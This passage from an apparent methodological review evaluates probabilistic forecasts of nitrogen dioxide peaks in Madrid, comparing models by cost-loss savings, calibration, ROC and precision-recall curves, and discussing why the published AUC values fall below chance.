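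The counts also show a calibration problem. If the probabilities were right, every warning would have at least a 50% chance of being a hit, so at least half of a model's warnings should be hits. The share is 76% for QGB, but only 37% for the neural network and 26% for quantile linear regression. Some of this shortfall could be bad luck, because the episodes are clustered in a few spells of still air. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the neural network, because it issued 350 warnings.

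#### Ranking the models by cost

Compared with never acting, a hit saves 1 − r and a false alarm wastes r, in units of the preventable loss. A model's total saving is therefore:

Saving = hits − r × (hits + false alarms)

This needs only the two published counts, because every model faced the same peaks.

| Cost-loss ratio | Neural network | QGBL | QGB | Distributional forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
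| 10% | **96** | 76 | 63 | 3 |
| 25% | 44 | **52** | 49 | 2 |
| 50% | −44 | 13 | **25** | 2 |
| 80% | −149 | −35 | −4 | **1** |

The neural network leads at ratios below 20%, QGBL from there to 30% and QGB from 30% to 75%. Above 75% the distributional forests lead because their three warnings were all correct, but three warnings are too few to support a recommendation. The model that Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte chose is the right one for a city with fairly costly restrictions. A city with cheap restrictions, at a ratio of 10%, would have lost about a third of the possible saving by choosing it.

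Even this ranking is provisional, because all the counts use a 50% threshold. A city with a ratio of 10% should act when the forecast probability of a peak reaches 10%, and at that threshold QGB would give more warnings and find more peaks. The neural network may lead at low ratios only because its median rises above 180 more readily. Random forests and nearest neighbours never gave a warning, perhaps because both tend to forecast too little NO2 and their medians never reach 180. They might do well at a lower threshold. The evaluator should recalibrate each model and recount its hits and false alarms at the threshold r.

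The preprint also doesn't state how many peaks there were to detect. If the counts cover all 60 hours of every daily forecast, a base rate of 0.3% implies roughly 320 peaks, so the neural network would have detected about 40% and QGB about 23%. The counts would then mix forecasts for the next hour with forecasts for two days later, but Madrid needs forecasts for about 20 to 36 hours ahead to make its decision.

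### ROC curves when peaks are rare

A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible action threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen peak received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen hour without one, with ties counting as half. A perfect forecast has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 0.5.

Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte rejected the ROC curve as "not directly applicable" because the two kinds of error may have different costs. That is a fair objection to the area, which involves no costs at all. The curve itself handles costs easily. Moving a little to the right along it adds false alarms, which cost r each, and moving up adds hits, which save 1 − r each. With s as the base rate, the best point is where the slope of the curve is:

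Slope = r / (1 − r) × (1 − s) / s

For Madrid's base rate of 0.3% and equal costs, the slope is 332, so raising the false alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile only if it raises the hit rate by at least 33 points. Since a well-behaved curve gets flatter towards the right, and the hit rate can't exceed 100%, the best point must lie where the false alarm rate is below 1/332, or 0.3%. The other 99.7% of the graph's width is irrelevant to the decision. At a ratio of 10%, the slope is 37 and only the first 2.7% of the width is useful.

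The area can therefore favour a system that no city would want. Take 100,000 hours with 300 peaks, and two systems that each give a simple yes or no:

| | Sparing system | Eager system |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Hits | 150 | 270 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 9,970 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The eager system has the larger area and the higher Peirce score (0.80, compared with 0.50 for the sparing system), but it is the better choice only at ratios below about 1.2%.

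The AUC also ignores calibration. Halving every probability doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the curve stays the same. The weather study *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) counts this as an advantage, because a better AUC then can't come from recalibration alone. An authority that uses the probabilities as stated needs a separate calibration check.

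#### Missing parts of the curve

Small ensembles cause a further problem (Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, 2021, *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*). If no member exceeds the threshold, the forecast probability is zero, so the forecast can't distinguish a fairly risky day from a safe one. The points on the ROC curve crowd into the bottom left corner, and a long straight line joins the last of them to the top right. As a rule of thumb, half of the curve is missing when the base rate is one divided by the number of members. In Madrid, where the base rate is 0.3% of hours, an ensemble would need about 330 members to show even half of the curve.

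Ben Bouallègue and Richardson measured the effect on forecasts of more than 50 mm of rain in a day, which occurred in about 1% of cases. Forecasting one day ahead instead of five raised the AUC by 4.8%. Adding random noise to each of the 50 members of the five-day forecasts, to allow for rain varying within a grid cell, raised it by 4.5%. Drawing the noise twice for each member, to get 100 members, raised it by 7.9%, although the extra members contained no new information about the weather. Ensembles of different sizes can therefore have very different AUCs for reasons unrelated to skill.

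One remedy is to fit a smooth curve through the points, which removed the effect in these experiments but extrapolates from very little data when events are rare. The other is to rank the days with a probability of zero by the ensemble's average, for which a pollution forecaster could use the average forecast concentration. In the rain experiment, this ranking increased the economic value only for users with ratios below 2%, so it would be unlikely to help a city decide on a driving ban.

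#### Why the Madrid areas are below 0.5

All ten Madrid models have a published AUC between 0.23 and 0.30, far below the 0.5 of a random forecast. Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte concluded that the AUC was not a good metric because the models differed so little. They did not comment on the values being worse than chance. Such values can't be right for models that found dozens of peaks with few false alarms.

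A likely explanation is that the software gave a score of zero to every test set without peaks, though this is only an inference. The AUC is undefined without a peak, and many test sets would have had none, because each covered a single lead time and NO2 is low at night. Suppose a share q of the test sets contained peaks and each had an AUC of A, while the rest scored zero. The average is then qA and the standard deviation A√(q(1 − q)). The neural network's published average of 0.28 and standard deviation of 0.41 give a q of 32% and an A of 0.88.

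The same calculation for the other nine models gives shares between 31% and 33%, as expected if all ten were tested on the same hours and the same two-thirds of the test sets had no peaks. The corrected areas range from about 0.73 for quantile linear regression to 0.92 for random forests and distributional forests. If the correction is right, the models differ considerably, and random forests, which never gave a warning under the 50% rule, were among the best at ranking hours by risk.

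#### Precision-recall curves

The usual advice for rare events is to replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of warnings that are right against the hit rate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the standard reason, that many false alarms can still amount to a low false alarm rate. The eager system has a false alarm rate of only 10%, yet under 3% of its warnings are right.

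In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally better for comparing models when events are rare. They show that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which the event is more common. An evaluator who pooled all of a city's stations could therefore favour a model that improved at the most polluted ones but stayed poor elsewhere.

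*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) points out that the authority cannot use either area to decide when to act. An evaluator who wants a graph can still use the ROC curve by enlarging the bottom left corner and marking the point that fits the authority's ratio and base rate. Pic (2026) advises comparing only curves that never get steeper towards the right, a condition the slope rule also needs. Forecasters can meet it by first recalibrating with isotonic regression.

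### What the published Madrid article kept

Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte extended the data to the end of 2019 for their 2021 journal article. QGB still had the best CRPS, at 8.04 µg/m³, just ahead of QGBL at 8.10. The neural network rose from eighth place to third, at 9.27 µg/m³, so its earlier count of 131 hits and 219 false alarms may no longer reflect its performance.

The article leaves out the section on forecasting peaks, along with the hits, false alarms and AUCs. Its abstract still presents detecting pollution peaks as a use of such forecasts, but the results no longer include a test of it. The article also still describes the narrow distributions as no critical problem, because the main interest is often in the upper tail. An authority should conclude the opposite, because a distribution that is too narrow gives too little probability to the upper tail.

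The article's reliability diagrams suggest that natural gradient boosting and the combination of linear regression with nearest neighbours were better than the other models at the 90th percentile, although both have a CRPS more than 1 µg/m³ worse than QGB's. Levels at the 90th percentile are far more common than peaks at the 99.7th, so this doesn't show that either model would be better at 180 µg/m³. Still, a city that acts at a 10% or 20% probability should include both in its own test before choosing QGB.
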